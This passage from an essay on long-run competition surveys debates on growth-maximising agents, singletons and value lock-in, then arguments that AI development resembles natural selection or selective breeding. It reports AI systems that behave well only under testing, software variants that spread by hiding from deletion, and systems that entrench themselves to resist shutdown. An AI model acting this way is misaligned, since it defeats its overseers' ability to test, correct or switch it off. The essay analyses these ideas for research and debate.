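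A paperclip-maker would face the same difficulty, so it would want an agreement to travel slowly as much as the incumbent would. A growth-maximiser would not want one, because it considers burning galaxies a good use of them. An arms race raises the same problem, since a growth-maximiser would willingly keep building weapons.

The incumbent could still try to bargain with its rival. In the earlier race for 100 galaxies, each side won half and burned 30% of its share. If the incumbent offered 60 of the 100 in return for a slow and peaceful division, it would keep 40 usable galaxies instead of 35. A growth-maximiser that cared more about how much it consumed than how fast might accept, since it would get 60 galaxies instead of 50. But the rival would use the extra territory to grow, and the incumbent would enter the next negotiation with 40% of the galaxies instead of half. The incumbent would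 reduce waste by accepting some of the displacement it wanted to avoid.

It is not obvious that growth-maximisers would ever appear. Carlsmith concedes that he picked this rival from all possible sets of values because it is so troublesome, and that the process that actually produces competitors might never produce it. But selection could gradually move agents towards it, because those that come to like power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over those that seek it only as a means. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will understand that they simply value having more descendants, because a single abstract goal would guide them better in unfamiliar surroundings. Selection could act on a population whose members differed slightly in patience, but not on one whose members were all perfectly patient.

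### Handicaps that come from the values themselves

Most of the other failures on Carlsmith's list can occur without such a strange rival. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break treaties cannot use strategies that require those acts. But the refusal may also help it, since others prefer to deal with agents they can trust. Which effect is larger depends on how often agents meet again and how easily they catch cheats.

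Sometimes the winning strategy is itself harmful. If the fastest way to grow involved tyranny or huge numbers of suffering workers, an agent that cared about suffering could copy it only by causing what it wanted to prevent. Spending its resources well later might not make up for that. One reply is that free societies have competed well against dictatorships. Carlsmith answers that this record covers about a hundred years and only a few of the political systems that might exist.

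An incumbent that protects biological humans has a weakness its rivals lack, because they can threaten the people it protects. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that cares only about paperclips and threatens to release an engineered plague. He thinks the incumbent could, as a last resort, put people into storage and revive them later, though most people would hate the idea. He adds that machines also depend on a lot of vulnerable infrastructure, so the rivals may be vulnerable too.

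The expense of keeping people alive is less of a problem than their vulnerability, provided that it stays fixed. Suppose an incumbent's wealth would grow at rate r if it reinvested everything, and that looking after its dependants takes a constant amount each year, equal to 1% of its income at the start. If its initial wealth is W₀, its wealth after t years is

W(t) = W₀ × (0.99e^(rt) + 0.01)

A rival with no dependants multiplies its wealth by e^(rt). If the incumbent's spending on its dependants is fixed, it ends up about 1% poorer than it would otherwise have been, and then falls no further behind. If the spending always took 1% of income, the incumbent's share would fall towards zero for as long as growth continued. A promise to look after ten billion people is therefore much safer for the incumbent than a promise to give them 1% of all future income.

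Some values are also easier to spread by argument. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win converts more easily than subtle human ideals. People who hold those subtle ideals cannot copy that strategy. They could avoid manipulation by restricting whom they talk to, but this would also cut them off from useful contact.

Agents may gain an advantage by acting before they think. An agent that never reflects can keep growing through a strategy that causes suffering it would regret if it did reflect. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk adds that a race to launch space probes would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. But careless agents make more mistakes, and Blume and Easley's theorem implies that false beliefs can wipe out an investor. Recklessness is most advantageous when other people share the losses, as when a company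 gambles on a technology that might destroy everyone.

### The cost of trustworthy successors

A patient agent gains nothing from waiting if its successors no longer want the same things when the time comes to spend. Preventing this takes resources, and Carlsmith notes that agents who care less about value drift can save them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues more generally that insisting on its own goals puts an agent at a disadvantage. Such an agent has to check each successor before handing over power and may have to avoid unfamiliar designs that it cannot check, while an agent that is content with any powerful successor can try any design. The post compares the cautious kind to religious believers who avoid learning things that might disturb their faith, and the other kind to countries whose colonies broke away and became powerful in their own right.

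Suppose each redesign makes a lineage 10% richer, and a careless lineage completes six redesigns in the time a careful one takes to complete and check five. After 50 redesigns, the careful lineage is about 117 times as rich as at the start. The careless one has made 60 and is about 304 times as rich. If they began with equal wealth, the careful lineage now has 28% of their combined wealth. But if each unchecked redesign has a 10% chance of losing the founder's goals, the chance that those goals survive all 60 is about 0.2%, so the careless founder's wealth almost certainly ends up with successors who have other goals. A founder who wanted art would therefore do far better to be careful, but more and more of the world would belong to the successors of founders who did not care what their successors wanted.

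According to the post, agents that build close likenesses of themselves also have more descendants like themselves, so competition should favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, lower where new territory or new technology rewards haste. The post puts the chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* had a similar worry, that the goal-preserving agents people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. This answers the worry about short-sighted rivals, but not about rivals that plan well and do not care who inherits the future.

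The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even a single AI system in control of the Earth might fear competition from extraterrestrials, and so rush to build more powerful successors whose goals it could not fully verify.

The size of the handicap depends on how much is left to invent. With the figures above, a careless rival that began with 0.1% of all wealth would catch up with a careful incumbent after the incumbent made about 360 redesigns. If technology stopped improving before then, the careless lineage would lose its advantage, and the incumbent could copy its last successful design and take its time checking it.

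### Arriving first

Physical limits also affect how much a growth-maximiser can gain in space. Suppose its probes travel at 0.99 of the speed of light and the incumbent's travel at 0.98, a far larger gap than Shulman expected. The times they need to cross a billion light-years are

1,000,000,000 / 0.99 ≈ 1,010.1 million years

1,000,000,000 / 0.98 ≈ 1,020.4 million years

so the growth-maximiser arrives about 10 million years earlier. If both leave the same place at the same time, the territory is empty and whoever arrives first can keep it, that settles the matter, as a lead of one day would.

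A different starting point or a head start can help the slower side. At these speeds, the slower civilisation reaches stars first on the side facing away from its rival, out to about 98 times the distance between their starting points. If they start 10 light-years apart, it can claim stars only within 980 light-years in that direction, a small corner of the Milky Way. If they start 10 million light-years apart, it can claim galaxies out to 980 million light-years. A growth-maximiser that leaves 1,000 years after the incumbent catches up with the incumbent's front after about 97,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. A head start therefore helps a lot within one galaxy but much less between galaxies.

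These calculations don't cover territory that already has an owner. Suppose the incumbent holds 1,000 galaxies and the growth-maximiser is the first to reach another 9,000. The incumbent's share falls to 10%, but it still has all 1,000 of its galaxies. The growth-maximiser would have to defeat the defenders already there to take them.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that space favours defenders over attackers, and concluded that leaving growth-maximisers completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That conclusion follows only if growth-maximisers are nearly harmless whenever defence is easy. But in the example above, an incumbent with perfect defences still ends up with only a tenth of the galaxies. The estimate therefore also depends on Shulman's claim that patient agents can spread almost as fast as growth-maximisers.

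The same commenter put the chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, at around 40%. If somebody always triggered it when it was possible, and this risk was independent of the earlier one, the expected loss would rise from 20% to 52%. A small group could trigger it as easily as a large one, and a patient incumbent would gain nothing by doing the same, because no resources would be left to use.

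## The view that a single lasting power could end the competition

It would take a power that reaches everywhere to stop growth-maximisers wherever they appeared, or to prevent an act that a small group could carry out anywhere, such as triggering vacuum decay. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a power that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. Many singletons could exist, however, if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

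A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also exist without a government, as in Bostrom's imagined moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can detect cheats, everyone else does better by joining. A singleton could also interfere little in people's lives. A machine might enforce a few basic rules almost unnoticed and let people pursue as many different goals as they do in a liberal democracy.

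The power to tax is enough to change which agents are fit. In the earlier example, one group's wealth grew 10% a year while the artists' grew 9%. An annual tax of 0.91% on the faster group's wealth, spent on anything except growth, would reduce its growth to 9% as well. If two countries started with equal wealth and their people reinvested everything, a country with this tax would have about 40% of the wealth of an untaxed neighbour after a century. A singleton has no such neighbour, but it would have to find all the wealth, because an agent that hid its holdings would grow faster than everyone who paid.

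Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But no power has ever governed the whole world, and the economist Leander Heldring (2025) concludes in *Historical Government* that government did not evolve steadily towards its modern form and that collapses were frequent. Many states grew partly to fight other states, and that motive would disappear before the last merger into a single world power.

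Besides the trend, Bostrom cites two ways a single power could arise. A group with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. A catastrophe could also persuade governments to give up some of their independence, as the world wars led them to found the League of Nations and the United Nations.

### Goals that outlast their holders

A singleton that collapsed after a century would only postpone the competition. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could keep a set of goals in control for millions of years or more. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. His example is a dominant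 power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever.

The power begins by training an AI system that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. Written constitutions can last for centuries, but each generation of judges interprets them differently. Storing the AI system preserves the interpreter along with the text, and error-checked copying could keep the file exact for a very long time.

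Next, AI systems take over enforcement. The constitutional AI might govern directly, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to that AI. These systems need to learn, and learning could change their goals, so the power regularly reloads the original constitutional AI to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

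Nobody in this arrangement has to die or hand over power. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on the site Econlib (2005) that succession is the weak point of totalitarian states. While freer countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see may destroy their faith in the system. After Stalin died, for example, Khrushchev relaxed the regime's rule. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

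Storing the AI in several places protects it from accidents. Suppose there are ten vaults, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any century, and the survivors replace any losses before the next century begins. If the accidents are independent, all ten vaults will be destroyed in the same century only about once in 10²⁰ centuries. The extra vaults protect much less against an enemy, who could plan to attack all ten at once.

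The remaining threat to a lasting power is revolt. Past dictators depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire, but AI soldiers loyal to the constitution would not, and they could watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. MacAskill thinks a ruler might not even need to watch the citizens, because if people could choose the preferences of the next generation, the ruler could fill the country with citizens who sincerely supported the regime.

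In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson disputes the claim that immortality leads to stable values. He notes that cities and firms can outlive all their members and still change their values. Software can also last forever, yet programmers keep changing what it does. He also doubts that an AGI's values would stay in a separate part of its mind, unchanged while the rest learned. MacAskill's plan does not require this separation, because the preserved original AGI can judge the systems that have changed. But the original would have to understand systems that had learned far more than it had, and it would preserve the constitution its makers intended only if they had trained it correctly.

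### From ten years to forever

A government might not need all this technology when it first takes power. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this view, a point of no return could come well before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

Whether the process works depends on how quickly the leaders' risk of losing power falls from one term to the next. Longer terms alone are not enough. If the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the risk is 5% in every term, the leaders have about a 60% chance of surviving the first ten terms, which cover 10,230 years. Their chance of lasting forever is still zero. But if the risk also halves with each term, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

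MacAskill expects AGI to remove many of the things that have upset regimes in the past. Rulers would make fewer mistakes, and new inventions would not disrupt a society that had discovered nearly everything. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He expects this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement, and it covers many kinds of lasting influence besides a single lasting power.

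### Competition inside the incumbent

Even a power with no outside rivals has parts that may compete with one another. Nearly all the cells in a human body start with the same genes, but a mutation can make one of them divide when it should not, and its descendants inherit the mutation. The resulting tumour grows even though it will die with the body. Natural selection among the cells happens within a single lifetime, without any planning.

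A government department can spread in a similar way. Suppose a government has 1,000 departments with equal budgets, and one is slightly better at asking for money, so its budget grows 2% faster than the others' each round. After about 350 rounds, it will have half of all spending. That would take 350 years with annual budgets, but less than a year if the departments consisted of AI systems that could request more copies of themselves every day. The officials who approved each request might see nothing wrong with it.

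Carlsmith mentions internal conflict as one reason it might be impossible to control competition. Selection happens at many levels of a society at once, and he asks whether a singleton would have to stop all of it, and what that would mean.

One response is to give the parts as little reason to compete as possible. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, lists the properties that make a group resemble a single organism: its members communicate, act together, share a fate and differ little in traits they can pass on, and the group has ways of settling conflicts of interest in its own favour. Cancer shows that a shared fate is not enough, because the body also needs to catch cells that stop cooperating.

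### Copies that accept deletion

Uploads might meet Kesebir's conditions much better than people do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. He argues that such groups would do very well in an open market. A superorganism could save a worker at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, which might raise output severalfold. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would resist being deleted. If copying had already pushed wages down to running costs, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these uploads for computers.

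Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same person. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and built an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. An upload who agreed with the first group might see being replaced by a copy from last night as no worse than waking up after a party and not remembering it. Other uploads might care more about a cause than about themselves.

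Deletion also limits value drift. A superorganism can test a saved upload thoroughly, run copies of it for a short time, and replace them before experience changes their loyalties. Suppose it runs a billion copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of going rogue and seeking resources for itself. About 1,000 will go rogue every day. If the group replaces every copy each night, no rogue lasts long enough to build a following. Without replacement, there would be about 365,000 rogues after a year, even if none reproduced. This method depends on guarding the saved original and the replacement machinery, because a rogue that altered either could spread its changes to every copy.

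Shulman suggests that copies of a trusted upload could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with perhaps one copy for each of the other residents. This would be an enormous burden for a country with competitors, since half its population would be monitoring the rest. A singleton could sustain it more easily because it has no competitors.

Superorganisms that distrusted each other might also build a singleton by agreement. Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies from every side, running inside a program that all sides can check. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently but could send only short, public messages. The inspectors would then return to their saved state, so they could not take secrets back to their own sides.

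In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that sharing values takes more resources than Shulman assumes. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The group loses that knowledge if it resets them, but otherwise their values may diverge, and finding the changes could take a lot of work. Hanson observes that both evolution and human organisations achieve close agreement on values in small units, such as a single brain or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. He also thinks ordinary contracts could provide many of the same benefits. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay its running costs.

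These points give good reason to doubt that market competition alone would produce a single worldwide superorganism. They are weaker objections to a singleton that uses copies only for its police, army and resource-allocation offices, and lets everyone else trade and disagree. Even in this smaller group, though, choosing each new generation of copies by their performance is a form of selection, and it could favour copies that had lost the original goals. Shulman accepts that fierce competition between superorganisms could force them to take this risk. A singleton would be under less pressure to do so, but it would still have to avoid keeping the best performers without checking their goals.

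### Decay without competitors

A singleton might also fail because it had nobody to compete with. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson collects examples of systems that decay with age. Each change to a large program tends to make its parts depend more on one another, so later changes become harder, until programmers rewrite the program from scratch. Legal systems become more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate much less. He also cites a 2023 analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

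In most of these cases, something new eventually replaces the decaying system. A singleton may have nothing to replace it, so its subjects could live with the decay for a very long time. If the decay reached the police and the army, the singleton might break up and competition would begin again.

The evidence comes from institutions and software that people run and maintain, so it may not carry over to a government run by AI systems that can inspect and rewrite themselves. Lost innovation would also matter less once there was little left to invent. Hanson himself asks whether a very simple system, made of parts that barely depend on one another, could avoid the problem.

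Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could contain many different societies and learn from the ones that did well. It might even use evolution deliberately to create variety. This would reduce stagnation, but it would also bring back the selection that the singleton was supposed to control. The singleton would have to make sure that the societies that grew also served its goals, and that none became strong enough to challenge it.

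### Tyranny and frozen mistakes

A bad singleton would remove the outside pressures that provide some protection today when a country goes wrong. Bostrom notes that people can leave such a country, other states can overtake or invade it, and its citizens can see better ways of living elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that governments compete for businesses and skilled workers, which gives them a reason not to tax too heavily.

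Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (reproduced by Econlib, 2008). He worries that people might create one while trying to prevent other catastrophes. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists technologies that Caplan thinks could help such a government last, including better surveillance, ways of engineering people's behaviour and longer lives for its leaders. MacAskill adds that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths.

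In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. Such a government can use every method in the lock-in argument, whereas an incompetent tyranny may collapse.

Supporters of a singleton can answer that the same methods would protect a good constitution. Shulman points out that trusted copies could enforce liberal democracy as easily as dictatorship. A singleton's role might also be limited to stopping mass killing and theft, which would leave it far less power to abuse. But the machinery for detecting a secret army could also be used to find political opponents, so much would depend on who controlled it at the start and whether anyone could remove them.

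Even a well-meaning singleton could preserve its founders' mistakes. If the people of 1700 had been able to fix their moral views permanently, they might have kept slavery forever. MacAskill worries that people will one day be able to make themselves permanently certain of a religion or political ideology, and to pass that certainty on to their children. This would remove one way moral views may improve, which is that younger generations see things differently from the older ones they replace.

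A lasting power could lock in a procedure for debate and amendment instead of a fixed set of values, but any procedure that can correct a mistake can also introduce one. The original goals may drift away through many small changes if amendments are easy, and the founders' mistakes will remain if amendments are nearly impossible. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls the need to lock in some institutions to prevent worse lock-in "the lock-in paradox". Hanson objects that any power able to hold back competition for centuries while people reflected would probably lock in its own values.

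Carlsmith warns that people tend to judge central control by its best version, which they might not get. An attempt to control competition could instead end in totalitarianism, or in something like a guild that keeps out newcomers and stops learning. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Attempting control can be worth the risk, depending on the alternatives. Suppose unrestricted competition would preserve 40% of the future's potential value, ideal control would preserve all of it, and failed control would preserve 5%. Attempting control then has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above about 37%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the threshold would be lower if competition preserved almost nothing of value.

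Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least on growth-maximisers. A ban on them alone would leave most other ways of living untouched. But since growth-maximisers may emerge only gradually, Carlsmith thinks the case for restraint also applies to partial versions of them. A ban that covered partial versions would have to limit how much an agent may want power, and enforcing it would require inspecting minds.

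## Two views of AI today: natural selection or selective breeding

No single power controls AI development. Companies and governments compete to build the most useful systems, copy the ones that do well and abandon the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this competition is natural selection and will tend to produce selfish AI. His critics reply that it is closer to dog breeding, because people decide which systems to copy and mostly choose helpful ones.

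### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions because users want them for different jobs, developers reuse earlier designs, and people adopt some agents more than others. Web browsers have gone through something similar. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but people gradually stopped using it, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

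Meeting these conditions shows only that selection will occur. Hendrycks makes the more controversial claim that selection will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. The killings make the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own. Hendrycks similarly imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody wants to remove it. The second will probably last longer, even if neither has any wish to survive.

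He also expects agents with looser rules to do better. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, which depends on enforcement. If a violation earns $100 and the fine is $1,000, breaking the law is profitable on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If customers also abandon an agent after a scandal, the chance has to be lower still.

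Competition explains why developers would let this happen. Hendrycks expects companies to check an AI system's decisions carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without a mistake, because competitors that skip the checks work faster. He also imagines military commanders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may take the risk even if losing control could kill everyone. Hendrycks thinks developers have already traded safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules IBM's Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but nobody can read a modern neural network in the same way.

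Animals evolve to cooperate, usually with relatives, with partners who can repay them or with members of their own group. Hendrycks expects these kinds of cooperation to work better among AI systems than between AI systems and people. Once AI is better at everything, people will have little to offer in return for help, much as ravens have little to offer people now. Humans are also not kin to AI systems, and are much more closely related to cows.

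Hendrycks doubts that developers could breed selfishness out of AI agents clever enough to notice when they are being tested. Such agents might behave well only during tests, just as Volkswagen's cars produced low emissions in official tests but polluted more on the road. Societies have also punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment. And a developer that has to select the most competitive system to stay in business gets the same result as natural selection, so Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. His proposed remedies include regulation, a separate "conscience" module that blocks immoral actions, and a coalition of AI systems that restrains any member trying to dominate the others. He would also avoid giving AI systems rights for several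 decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained on Marginal Revolution, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that Hendrycks draws extreme conclusions from purely verbal arguments, although economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, since few people want ruthless assistants. In his model, people could also use contracts to reward AI systems for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk. Harris and Lo and Zhao have since built formal models of AI evolution, but Cowen was right about the 2023 argument. Hendrycks himself says that the remaining question is how intense the selection will be, and he gives no way to calculate it.

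### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, makes a more cautious version of the argument, without claiming that AI already evolves freely. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the tests and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that self-copying in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

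If so, the danger could arrive long before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. An efficient self-copying program would not have to be hostile to cause harm, because as it spread it would use more and more of the electricity and computing power that people also need.

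AI systems can also exchange ready-made parts. A developer can add an adapter, a small file that changes how a model behaves, or merge two models. An improvement made in one lineage can then appear in another almost immediately. In nature, by contrast, each organism has to evolve its own solutions, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*.

The most important claim in *Evolvable AI* is that imperfect control of reproduction selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a program replaces itself with 15 copies a day and security teams delete 95% of them. Each program leaves an average of 0.75 survivors a day, so a million programs dwindle to about 180 in 30 days. If the teams delete only 90% of the copies of one additional variant because it hides slightly better, it leaves an average of 1.5 survivors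 a day and has about 190,000 descendants after 30 days. Hiding would have given the variant no advantage if nobody had deleted anything. The teams would have to delete more than about 93% of its copies to stop it, and a later variant that hid even better could still escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three scientists want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete.

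They also argue that the long record of successful animal breeding is poor evidence about AI. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether they can control the cows, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems deceive people and escape. Under the Price equation, selecting for one trait also changes any inherited trait that varies with it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate systems are hard to control, and 60 of those 100 score in the top half for ability. If developers copy only the top half, the hard-to-control share rises from 10% to 12% in one generation, even though they selected only for ability.

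The same example shows that breeders don't need perfect tests to prevent this. If they could also reject 12 of the 60, the share would fall slightly below 10%. However, rejecting only the easiest to catch could cause a different problem, since the remaining 48 would be the best at hiding.

*Evolvable AI* proposes that authorities restrict which systems may replicate, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they do not favor deception or loss of control. The three scientists think evolvable AI might begin a new major transition in evolution, comparable to those that shaped life on Earth. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

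### Why competition may not be enough

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued that people are too quick to predict evolution wherever they see competition. He was answering the claim that there is always selection pressure when resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and he asked how strong that pressure is.

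Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, whom it cannot copy when it spins off a subsidiary. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection cannot accumulate over more than about four generations. DNA copies itself with roughly one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3% advantage can stay intact over the 768 generations it may take to spread. Yudkowsky concludes that complex features of companies come almost entirely from human designers, and that bankruptcy adds little. Keeping the best of eight designs each year supplies at most three bits of information a year, or 30 bits over a decade, while an engineer can add thousands in one redesign.

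Self-copying nanodevices, machines built atom by atom, would have the opposite problem. Their heredity could be nearly perfect, but designers could leave almost no variation for selection to act on. They could encrypt the building instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the rest, which would make nearly every copying error fatal. The devices would also run out of material quickly. The descendants of one weighing a trillionth of a gram would outweigh the Earth after about 132 doublings. Evolution would then stop unless devices kept dying and making room for new ones.

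A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a single step of selection can cause a disaster. If one nanodevice lost the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants could overrun everything without evolving anything new. The reader added that Hanson's fastest colonists could take over the frontier in the same way if a few were there from the start.

This objection matters a lot for displacement, because a growth-maximiser that already holds 0.1% of resources only needs to multiply. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will accidentally evolve elaborate selfish instincts in a few generations of commercial products. It is much less reassuring about a selfish type that somebody has already built. It is also weaker for software that copies itself exactly, many times a day, than for models that engineers redesign every few months.

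### Domestication

In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published a direct reply to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this tells us which traits will spread. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolutionary processes differ along several dimensions and may be more or less Darwinian. The main contrasts they draw are these:

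| Feature | Typical natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small and random | Mostly deliberate, often large |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | By an environment without foresight | By developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing from competitors makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because it mixes lineages. *Evolvable AI* treats much the same exchange as a reason for alarm. Both can be right. Bacteria also pass genes to one another, which blurs their family tree but helps antibiotic resistance spread. A component that made AI systems harder to delete could spread similarly, even if the lineage it came from died out.

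Boudry and Friederich emphasize who does the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and gentleness, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. Their evolution satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions but produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, and then predicts results that they would expect only from blind selection.

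They caution that a domesticated system may still be dangerous, depending on what its breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Commercial pressure might still force breeders to accept traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer despite strong competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. But breeders did not understand genetics for most of history either. They sometimes got bad surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but their crops did not develop a drive to dominate.

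The aviation example is encouraging mainly where customers suffer from the product's failures. Passengers have a reason to avoid an unsafe airline. But a company may be happy with an AI agent that cheats its competitors or evades taxes, so customer choice could favour the trait that everyone else wants to eliminate. In such cases, safety depends on regulators.

Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that hide their selfishness from breeders. They answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution creates selfish AI, but training or careless design might create a selfish system first, and selection could then spread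 it.

Boudry and Friederich reach a conclusion about feral AI close to Hendrycks's. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would expect agents that resisted being switched off and might seek dominance. They cannot rule out that an accidental release or a malicious person could start such a contest. They add that very intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They see this as part of a long trend in which intelligence takes over from natural selection. That would do little to reassure an incumbent, since a growth-maximiser that designed its successors would be a more dangerous rival than one that left them to chance.

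### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied to *Evolvable AI* in a PNAS commentary, shortened from an essay in his newsletter. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees that breeding and blind evolution are fundamentally different, but disputes how close AI has come to blind evolution.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose, and that none of them can reproduce in the wild. He is right that people chose the tests, but the system shows that people can leave the design of new variants to the agents while keeping control of selection.

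*Evolvable AI* also points to models that anyone can download and change. Even if the original company selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their varied tastes made it less likely that everything would evolve in one direction. If an AI system is addictive, that is the fault of the people who wanted it to be, as with cigarettes. This answer addresses who is to blame more than which traits will spread. A criminal who breeds software to survive attempts to delete it will get much the same trait that blind selection would produce.

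Boudry observes that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a wish to survive or dominate must come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program only chooses moves, while developers now want AI agents that can run software, spend money and give instructions to other agents. Greater ability gives such an agent more ways around its controls, whatever its motives.

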